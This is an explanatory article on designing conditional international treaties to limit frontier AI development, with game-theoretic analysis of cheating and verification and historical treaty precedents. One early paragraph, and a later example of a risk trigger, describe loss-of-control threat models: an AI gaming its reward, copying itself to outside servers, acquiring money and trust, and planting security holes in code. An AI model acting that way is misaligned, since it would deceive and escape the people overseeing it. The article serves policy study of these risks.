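# Conditional AI safety treaties: designing an international agreement on advanced AI that holds when cheating pays

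## What a conditional AI safety treaty is

A conditional AI safety treaty is an international agreement that limits the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Its obligations take effect, or continue, only if a stated condition holds. The condition may concern who else has joined, whether other countries keep to the same limits, or how dangerous AI has become. No such treaty exists, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit in the Netherlands, proposed one under that name in November 2024 and published a fuller version in March 2025. Other groups have drafted stricter treaties.

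Advanced AI could bring commercial and military advantages, so a government may hesitate to accept limits on it unless its rivals do too. The same advantages give a government that has joined a treaty a reason to cheat, and that reason is stronger the more the government would gain and the longer the others would take to notice.

### Frontier models, training compute and loss of control

The proposals target frontier models, the small number of general-purpose AI systems that are the most powerful of their time. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) describe them as the few systems that companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers, and expect them to have the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities.

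To train a model, a developer adjusts it over a vast quantity of data until it performs well. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act classes models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train as having "systemic risk". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that regulators like this measure because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and because compute comes from physical chips that officials can count. It is still a rough filter, since better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute and any fixed threshold therefore goes out of date.

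Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop or correct it. Bengio and his co-authors trace the danger to training. The reward signal captures only part of what developers want, so a system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended, and no training data cover every situation the system will later meet. A capable system with an unintended goal might copy itself across server networks as computer worms do, acquire money, win people's trust, or plant security holes in the code it writes and use them later. They think such a system could marginalise humanity or drive it extinct.

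Experts disagree about how likely that is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of those authors, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920".

### Why restraint by one company or country falls short

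Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said that even developers who worry about AI fear slowing down, because rival companies or countries could get ahead. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports his remarks and an essay published days later by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slower pace. The Korea Times article endorses most of what Amodei asked for, including outside evaluators inside the companies, but adds that a single company cannot supply it and that governments have to agree.

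The problem repeats itself one level up. The same article puts the United States at roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at about 5. If China stopped alone, 85 per cent of capacity would carry on. If the United States stopped alone, a quarter would carry on, and China would have time to catch up. (The shares describe what countries have now, which may be a poor guide to what they could build once a rival had stopped.)

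Scholefield and her co-authors add two considerations unrelated to racing. The harms would cross borders, so a country that regulated its own companies perfectly would still be exposed to harm from other countries' companies. Many countries also take part in making AI hardware, so no government can check who is training what without help from abroad.

None of this shows that a treaty would work. The difficulty of trusting rivals is a reason to want an agreement, but it is also the main obstacle to one. The legal forum Just Security observes that treaties are hard to sustain because nobody has a credible way to verify claims about a model's capabilities, training runs or safety measures.

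### How a treaty comes to bind a country

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between States, governed by international law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that the convention wrote down customs that already had legal force.

Negotiators settle a text, and governments then sign it. If the text calls for ratification, signing does not yet bind a country to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the country not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A country ratifies the treaty by formally consenting to be bound by it, often after its legislature has approved. When the treaty enters into force, it becomes binding law for the countries that ratified it. Years can pass between these steps. The Vienna Convention opened for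 signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

Under the Convention, a country that has consented to the treaty is a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force yet. It becomes a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. A country that is not a party is a "third State", and the treaty cannot impose duties on it without its consent.

Measured against these rules, there is very little international law on advanced AI. Scholefield and her co-authors count the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no ceiling on what anyone may train. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders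 agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, which puts it outside the Convention's definition of a treaty. (An unwritten agreement can still have legal force, but other rules govern it.)

Negotiations on narrower subjects have also stalled. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the forum can act only if every member agrees. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the result was two more years of work on proposals that may be optional. Lawyers are pressing for more, including Koh and Walton (2026) in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. Trump has said that the United States opposes "globalist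 regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

### Three kinds of condition

People use the word "conditional" for three quite different clauses.

A *participation condition* is a clause under which the treaty binds nobody until named countries, or a set share of them, have joined. Suppose a treaty's limits on training apply to no one until both the United States and China have ratified, and France ratifies in the first year. France is now a contracting State, but its companies may go on training as before until both named countries have ratified, so it has risked very little by joining early.

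A *reciprocity condition* frees a party from a limit if another country breaks or exceeds it. Suppose the parties promise to train nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors then find that one of them has trained a model with ten times as much. The others may now go above the limit too. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention already has similar rules for ending or suspending a treaty after a breach. But only a party can breach a treaty, so Article 60 does not free the parties from the limit if a country that never joined trains the same model. Drafters who want the limits to lapse in that case have to say so in the text.

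A *risk trigger* is a test of danger that brings the treaty's limits into effect. Suppose the parties may train any model until a public testing body finds one that can copy itself to outside servers and keep running there without human help. From that day, every party must stop training models that are at least as capable.

These conditions are easy to confuse because under any of them a government can be inside a treaty and, for the moment, free of its limits. They depend on very different evidence. Anyone can look up whether China has ratified. Inspectors and intelligence services have to work out whether China is secretly exceeding a limit, and whether a model is too dangerous is a scientific judgement that honest experts may disagree about. Participation conditions and risk triggers switch limits on, while reciprocity conditions switch them off.

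A single treaty could contain all of them, but none can substitute for another. If twenty countries ratify a treaty whose only condition is a risk trigger, and China stays out, then the twenty must stop when the testing body finds a dangerous model, but China need not. Cautious governments want to avoid that position.

### The proposal called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The idea that international rules might wait for more capable AI is older than the term "conditional AI safety treaty". The Institute for Law & AI says that in 2023 several influential voices, including OpenAI, suggested that binding international governance might become necessary once AI reached a certain capability level.

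In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues put the idea in a form that others could adopt. They asked major AI companies to lay out "if-then" commitments, stating the specific safety measures they would take if their systems showed specific red-line capabilities. These commitments were meant to serve until regulation was ready. Separately, they asked governments for policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it slows.

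Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, extended the if-then commitment from companies to countries in an article for Time in November 2024. Each signatory would promise to stop every training run on its territory that might be unsafe once AI came too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, would decide when that point had been reached. Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, would be exempt. So would general systems whose developers could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say", 0.002 per cent a year, which Barten described as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. The figure looks illustrative. The paper that followed cites a US nuclear regulator's goal that is five times looser, a yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000.

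That paper, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, appeared in March 2025. Most of it reviews other people's proposals, and its last part recommends a treaty with these provisions:

- Development comes under regulation above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes set the figure, revise it, decide how to calculate it, and may add other measures.
- Models above the threshold undergo audits during their development. Safety institutes or other public bodies carry out some of the tests, with access to at least part of a model's inner workings.
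- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the parties ensure that its development pauses.
- Auditors, who may be accredited private firms, examine each developer's security, its risk procedures and its safety culture.
- Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, check who their customers are and report how much compute they use.
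- The parties verify compliance through the chip supply chain. They would use records of sales and purchases, customs and financial data, remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use, inspections and, if further research succeeds, components that track the chips themselves.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Its draft leaves the compute threshold blank, and the international proposals reviewed alongside it suggest figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory, although several of those proposals would let one build models that are forbidden to everyone else.

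Most of these duties would apply from the start, and only the pause waits for a finding of danger. It is less clear who would impose the pause. The paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but the provisions leave enforcement to the parties, so a finding would have no effect until a government acted on it. The institutes are also not yet equipped for the task. Barten's article listed China among the countries that had an institute. The paper, four months later, says that China has no official institute, though five Chinese organisations do similar work between them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article from late 2026, reports that China still has no specialised central body. It puts the American testing centre's yearly budget at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

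The condition in this proposal is a level of risk. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarizes it as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes judge its risks unacceptable. In the podcast interview *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), the hosts asked whether countries would keep a treaty text ready and adopt it once the danger was plain. Barten answered that they should commit now to pausing later, because each can then count on the others. He thinks even governments that doubt the danger could sign.

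Other campaigners oppose waiting. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) calls for an outright ban on AI vastly more capable than humans, on the ground that no technical means of controlling it is in sight. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) puts a similar demand into treaty language, and its preamble warns of "the deaths of all people".

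The Observatory's proposal lacks a participation condition, a clause that would make the treaty's obligations depend on which countries join. Barten wrote that the signatories should include at least the United States and China, and the paper says that the treaty would need both to be effective, but neither statement has legal effect. If forty countries negotiated the text as it stands, any one of them could block it, because the Vienna Convention's default rule is that a treaty with no provision on entry into force needs the consent of every negotiating State. If the drafters added an ordinary clause requiring twenty ratifications, the treaty could enter into force without either the United States or China, and its parties would be bound to a pause that did not bind the leading developers.

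## Working out when cheating pays

A participation condition naming the leading developers would prevent that outcome, but a country could still join and then cheat by secretly breaking the treaty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two problems and gives a rough idea of how good detection has to be.

### A game with four payoffs

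In this example, two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one country values each result. The rival's table is the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Country races** | T = 4 | R = 1 |

Racing brings a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither country would gain by switching alone.

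A treaty that binds each country as soon as it ratifies does not change this dilemma. If one country ratifies and complies while its rival stays out, the first gets 0 and the rival gets 4.

A participation condition that names both countries keeps the treaty from entering into force until both ratify. If only one ratifies, it remains free to race, so it gets R (1) instead of S (0). The country that stays out gets 1 instead of 4, because its rival goes on racing too. Ratifying is now worth 3 if the rival ratifies and 1 if it does not, while staying out is worth 1 either way, so a country never does worse by ratifying.

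This assumes that countries comply once they have ratified. But after the treaty enters into force, the participation condition has no further effect, and the two countries again face the payoffs in the original table, where a country whose rival complies gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. A government that expects this may not ratify at all. If it intends to comply but expects its rival to cheat, ratifying is worth 0 to it and staying out is worth 1.

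A reciprocity condition helps a little, but the honest country has to find out about the breach before it can make use of it.

### The minimum chance of detection

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and that the treaty then collapses and both countries race. A cheat gets R with probability q and T the rest of the time, so cheating is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average. Complying is worth C. Cheating fails to pay when

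q > (T − C) / (T − R)

The top of the fraction is what a country gains by cheating successfully. The bottom is how much worse off a cheat is if caught than if undetected. With the numbers above, q must exceed (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. If T, the prize for winning alone, rises from 4 to 10, q must exceed 7/9, about 78 per cent. If T is 100, q must exceed about 98 per cent, a detection rate no inspectorate could promise. Drafters can also change the other payoffs. If the treaty's own benefits raised C from 3 to 3.5 while T stayed at 4, q would only have to exceed one sixth.

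The formula assumes that inspectors detect cheating before it has won the cheat its advantage. If they discover the project only after breakout, when forbidden development has already given the cheat a decisive lead, the race is over, so the others cannot go back to it and the cheat keeps T. So q should count only the violations that inspectors find in time. If they eventually find 90 per cent of violations, but half of those too late, q is 45 per cent, which is more than enough when T is 4 but far too little when T is 10.

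A cheat has usually made some progress before anyone notices, so the resumed race may be worth more to it than to its rival. If the cheat values that race at 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from one third to one half. If it values the race at 3, as much as the treaty itself, nothing short of certain detection will deter it unless the other parties can impose a further penalty.

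### When winning alone is also a disaster

So far T has been larger than C. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that T is not larger than C for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both premises hold, they say, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in the lead.

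Their first reason is the risk of war. A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and a rival that saw this coming might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could. Tighter secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

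A system able to overwhelm any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an escape is more likely if the racers' assumptions are right, because an advantage becomes decisive only if capabilities improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop controls. They take no position on how likely it is in general. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gave the state over its enemies, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

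A government that takes these dangers seriously will value T below C. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, C is 10, T is 2, R is 1 and S is 0. (Their printed table agrees with their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If a country's rival restrains, the country now does far better by restraining too. But if the rival races, the country should still race, because 1 is better than 0. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as the assurance game or the stag hunt.

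Here no country wants to cheat on a rival that complies, so inspections serve to give each country enough confidence that its rival is complying. If a country puts the probability of its rival complying at p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

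This is less reassuring when C is only slightly larger than T, though. They write that their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly, and the good equilibrium would still exist. But if C is 3 and T is 2.9, with R and S as before, a country needs to be 91 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is the better choice.

They also give an example of how fear can start a race between countries that both dread it. In the example, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than catastrophe, so it builds. It would do better to hold back if inspections could bring the chance of a Chinese system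 below 10 per cent.

### Whether leaders share that belief

The ordering of T and C depends on what governments believe, and there is plenty of evidence that some influential people believe the opposite of Katzke and Futerman. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the thinking behind such proposals, which is that the strongest state deters attack and that slowing down for safety checks makes a country vulnerable. Advocates could cite the international relations scholar A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a preponderance of power prevents war because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. People who accept this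 reasoning will see winning alone as the safest outcome.

A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, shows how much turns on such beliefs. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If just one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

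(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with a good and a bad equilibrium, when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger.

Abraham and her co-authors assume that both governments judge the danger alike. If they don't, one unconvinced government is enough to produce a race. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains a country 1.6. A government that puts c at 3 will hold back if its rival does, but one that puts c at 1 will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried government then faces the catastrophe risk anyway, so its best move is to accelerate too and improve its odds of coming first.

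Detection can still keep the unconvinced government from cheating. If getting caught merely brings back the race, as assumed before, its payoffs imply that q must be at least 37.5 per cent. Governments cannot know how much the other side fears superintelligence, so drafters would be unwise to rely on that fear. They need detection good enough to deter a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

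How frightened would governments have to be before fear alone was enough? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a way to put numbers on it in a preprint that has not had peer review. They express the cost of losing control of a superintelligence as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, and they assume that a racing country that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

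- Below a cost of about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

Reducing the winner's advantage by 30 per cent halves the first threshold, to about 0.8. This suggests that measures to reduce that advantage may help a treaty as much as measures to increase concern about the risks. Roussel and his co-authors see concern about superintelligence rising but conclude that competition still dominates.

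In their model, the country that is behind is harder to restrain. If one side has a lead large enough to win 73 per cent of the time when both pause, then by the same formulas it will join a mutual pause once the cost reaches 0.4, while the laggard will not join until the cost reaches 2.8. This is because a pause in the model means that the contest continues at maximum safety, so somebody still wins it, usually the leader. Under a treaty that banned the technology altogether, the leader would be giving up a probable victory and might well be the more reluctant side.

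### The hardware-guarantee model

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse an agreement of that more demanding kind. It would rely on a proposed security processor built into AI chips, which could prove to outsiders what a chip had been used for or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine when countries would keep to such an agreement.

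They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe that harms everyone. Winning is worth U, a race ends in catastrophe with probability D, and the first country to defect goes on to win with probability W, provided there is no catastrophe. Restraint is stable when defection is worth less than cooperation:

U × (1 − D) × W < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that D is at least 0.1. Restraint is then stable if W is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A country would need odds of roughly three to one in its favor before cheating made sense. Aarne and Petrie think chips that could quickly expose a violation would make such odds very unlikely.

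The arithmetic is right, but a good deal rests on the 1.5. The table shows how the limit on W moves with the inputs.

| Value of a win | Catastrophe risk 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Every figure in the bottom row is below one half. A country that values a win at 3 would rather start an even race than keep the treaty, so even instant detection would not deter it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this value. They estimate that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put a win somewhere between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it had would put it near 1. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. Their estimate of the catastrophe risk has somewhat better support. In a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers,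 the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie reason that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that.

Their model fits into the earlier formula. Suppose that, barring catastrophe, a cheat that escapes detection is sure to win and one caught in time has an even chance. On the base figures, escaping detection is worth 1.35 and being caught in time is worth 0.675, so q must exceed 0.35/0.675, or 52 per cent. If a win is worth 2, q must exceed 89 per cent.

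Two passages in the appendix need correcting. The first gives 1/U as the level of catastrophe risk above which nobody would defect whatever the odds of winning, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For a win worth 1.5 that is 33 per cent, not 67, so the error makes restraint look harder than it is. The second makes restraint look too easy, by suggesting that a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join the treaty on plausible figures. On the base figures it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 comes to 1.08. The catastrophe risk would have to be about 17 per cent, or the laggard would have to offer the leader concessions that made cooperation at least 8 per cent more valuable. The leader can also make concessions to the laggard. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader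 shares other discoveries in return.

A more serious weakness is that the model gives defeat by a rival the same value as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on W would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The choice of hardware also affects W. Chips that only report violations leave every country free to respond, which keeps a defector's odds near even. But the race that followed could start very fast, because every country would have unrestricted chips ready. Chips that block forbidden training make cheating harder, but a country that found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Fear of that might keep some governments from signing.

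### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that when countries race to build AI, knowing more about each other's programmes does not always make everyone safer. In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes losing to another. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

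In one case, two teams are at maximum enmity, and their skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 per cent. If each also knows its rival's, the risk is 42 per cent, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. More competitors raise the risk in this case, from zero to 60 per cent with five teams and no information.

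*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies that finding. Openness can also reveal that rivals are far apart in capability, and they then compete less. The paper concludes that a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own, except where a small lead is very likely to bring victory. That exception resembles the race people fear most with superintelligence.

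These models describe open races, so they are not a reason to oppose inspections while a treaty holds. But they do matter for what inspections should reveal, because if the treaty collapsed, countries that had learned they were nearly level would have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. A check that shows only whether a country has exceeded a limit gives its rivals less information than one that shows how advanced its research is.

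A treaty that freezes a hostile rival just short of parity may leave it with the strongest temptation to cheat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back. A hostile state that is nearly as capable as the leader gambles, because it can win only by taking risks, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

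The same paper finds that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk. Aarne and Petrie's inequality has a similar implication for treaties. If a win is worth 1.5, research that cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 5 would mean that cheating paid once a defector's chance of winning exceeded 0.70, rather than 0.95. A treaty that bought time for safety research would then need better detection as the research succeeded, unless states relaxed the treaty's limits at the same pace.

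## Choosing who must join before anyone is bound

In a two-country game, the participation condition is simply that both countries ratify. The drafters of a real treaty must consider nearly two hundred governments, and can word the condition in at least four ways.

Drafters can name the countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. They can require a set number of ratifications from any countries, as the Vienna Convention did with 35, or require that the ratifying countries together hold a certain share of whatever the treaty limits, such as emissions or computing capacity. They can also let the duties grow as more countries join, so that the parties have only light duties while there are few of them.

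Requiring a set number of countries to join works when every country matters about equally, but in AI some matter more than others. A treaty can instead require countries that account for a set share of the relevant activity, or list the countries that must join. Both rules are meant to bring in the countries that matter most. The Kyoto Protocol relied on a share of emissions and took effect late, without the United States, the most important country it needed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because some of the countries it lists have not ratified it.

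### Kyoto's share of emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it. The industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A fixed table put the United States' share at 36.1 per cent, Russia's at 17.4 and Japan's at 8.5. No country could block the protocol alone, since even without the United States the other industrialised countries accounted for 63.9 per cent.

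In March 2001 the new US president, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol. Without the United States and Russia, the remaining countries held only 46.5 per cent, so Russia now had an unintended veto. Japan nearly had one too. If Japan had stayed out and Russia had joined, the rest would have held 55.4 per cent, and losing Australia's 2.1 per cent would have been enough to stop the protocol from taking effect.

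Russia made use of its position. In November 2001 the other governments agreed to almost double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this was bound to help ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after negotiators adopted it.

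Yet Russia had to do very little under the protocol. It only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen by roughly a third since the Soviet economy collapsed. The concessions it sought for ratifying reflected how badly the other countries needed it to join, and had little to do with the burden of complying.

The clause also let the protocol begin without the largest emitter in the group. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a successor would have to enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions. An entry-into-force clause only sets when a treaty starts, so it puts no pressure on a country that the others have decided they can proceed without.

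### The test ban's 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went to the other extreme by requiring 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect, 180 days later. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, these were the states with nuclear power or research reactors that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text. The list therefore covered the countries best placed to build a bomb, including those that, like India, did not want to be on it. India objected that the clause put pressure on a sovereign state, and it blocked consensus in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly.

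By the end of August 2026, 179 countries had ratified the test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required were not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

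Fewer of the 44 required states have ratified the treaty now than in 2012. The US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) lists 36, and there are now 35. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Moscow gave the American failure to ratify as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification. A country that ratifies early under a participation condition risks little, but it may see little reason to remain if the condition stays unmet for decades.

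The treaty provides for conferences at which the countries that have ratified it discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the condition. In their 2025 declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they could only regret "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states that still need to ratify and urge them to do so.

The test ban still has some value. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, although the treaty is not the only reason for the decline. A worldwide network of monitoring stations is already running. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so inspectors had no right to visit the alleged test sites when President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests in late 2025 and they denied it.

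### Why a threshold changes the incentive to join

No authority above governments can make them join a treaty or keep to it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which agreements could survive under those conditions. Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that when many countries share a problem, such agreements do little to solve it, and they achieve the least when the potential gains from cooperation are largest.

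A simpler game than his shows why. Five countries each have 10 points, which they can keep or put into a common project. Each point in the project gives every country 0.6 points, whether or not that country contributed.

| Number contributing | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

If all five countries contribute, each gets 30, but a country that leaves while the other four carry on gets 34, so it leaves. Members also gain by leaving a group of four or three. An agreement between two holds, because if one left, the other would get only 6 by contributing alone and would stop, leaving both with 10 instead of 12. If each point contributed to the project gives each country only 0.3, the stable group grows to four. But full cooperation would then give each country just 15, so a large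 coalition forms only when it achieves little.

A participation condition can remove the incentive to stay out. If the treaty binds nobody until all five countries have joined, a country that stays out gets 10 points instead of 34, because the others keep their points too, whereas each gets 30 if all five join. If the condition requires only four members, an outsider still gets 34 while each member gets 24, so every country has a reason to stay out and let the other four join.

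The threat behind the condition also has to be believable. If one country refused to join, the other four would do better to drop the condition and go ahead, since each would then get 24 instead of 10. A country may therefore hold out in the hope that they will. The threat is more believable in an AI treaty because, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country restrained alone does worse than one in an open race. China could hardly expect the United States to waive the condition and be bound alone.

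Governments may agree to a minimum participation clause even though it takes away their own chance to free-ride. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models the choice in three stages: countries settle the minimum, then decide whether to join, and then choose their policies. In the model, countries do choose a minimum that affects the outcome, but it may sustain only a partial coalition. For AI, a partial coalition is good enough only if it includes the right countries.

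MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015), in *How to design climate negotiations*, apply the same reasoning to what countries promise. They argue that individual pledges cannot solve the problem, even with regular reviews, but that a common commitment on the terms "I will if you will" can. In the five-country game, a government that pledges 10 points on its own gets 6 back, but it gets 30 back under a common commitment of 10 points, because all five countries contribute. For the climate, they recommend a single global carbon price, with payments to low-emitting countries to win their support for a high price. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the same ceiling on training compute for every party, instead of a limit each country sets for itself.

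### Participation and conditional offers in the laboratory

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested conditional offers on 195 people at Heidelberg University, most of them students. They played in groups of five for 20 rounds, with the payoffs in the table above. In some groups, each player could only contribute or refuse. In the others, a player could also offer to contribute if at least a certain number of others did. A computer then picked the outcome with the most contributors that satisfied every offer. Suppose three players each ask for two others, the fourth asks for all four others, and the fifth refuses. Then only the first three contribute.

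Groups that could make conditional offers contributed significantly more, mainly in the last ten rounds. Reischmann notes that in ordinary games of this kind, contributions usually start at 40 to 60 per cent of the maximum and then decline. The result held in 15 groups where everyone had the same payoffs. It also held in 24 groups where each player had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and only that player knew whether they would gain. The second version looks more like AI politics, because some governments doubt that there is any danger to avoid.

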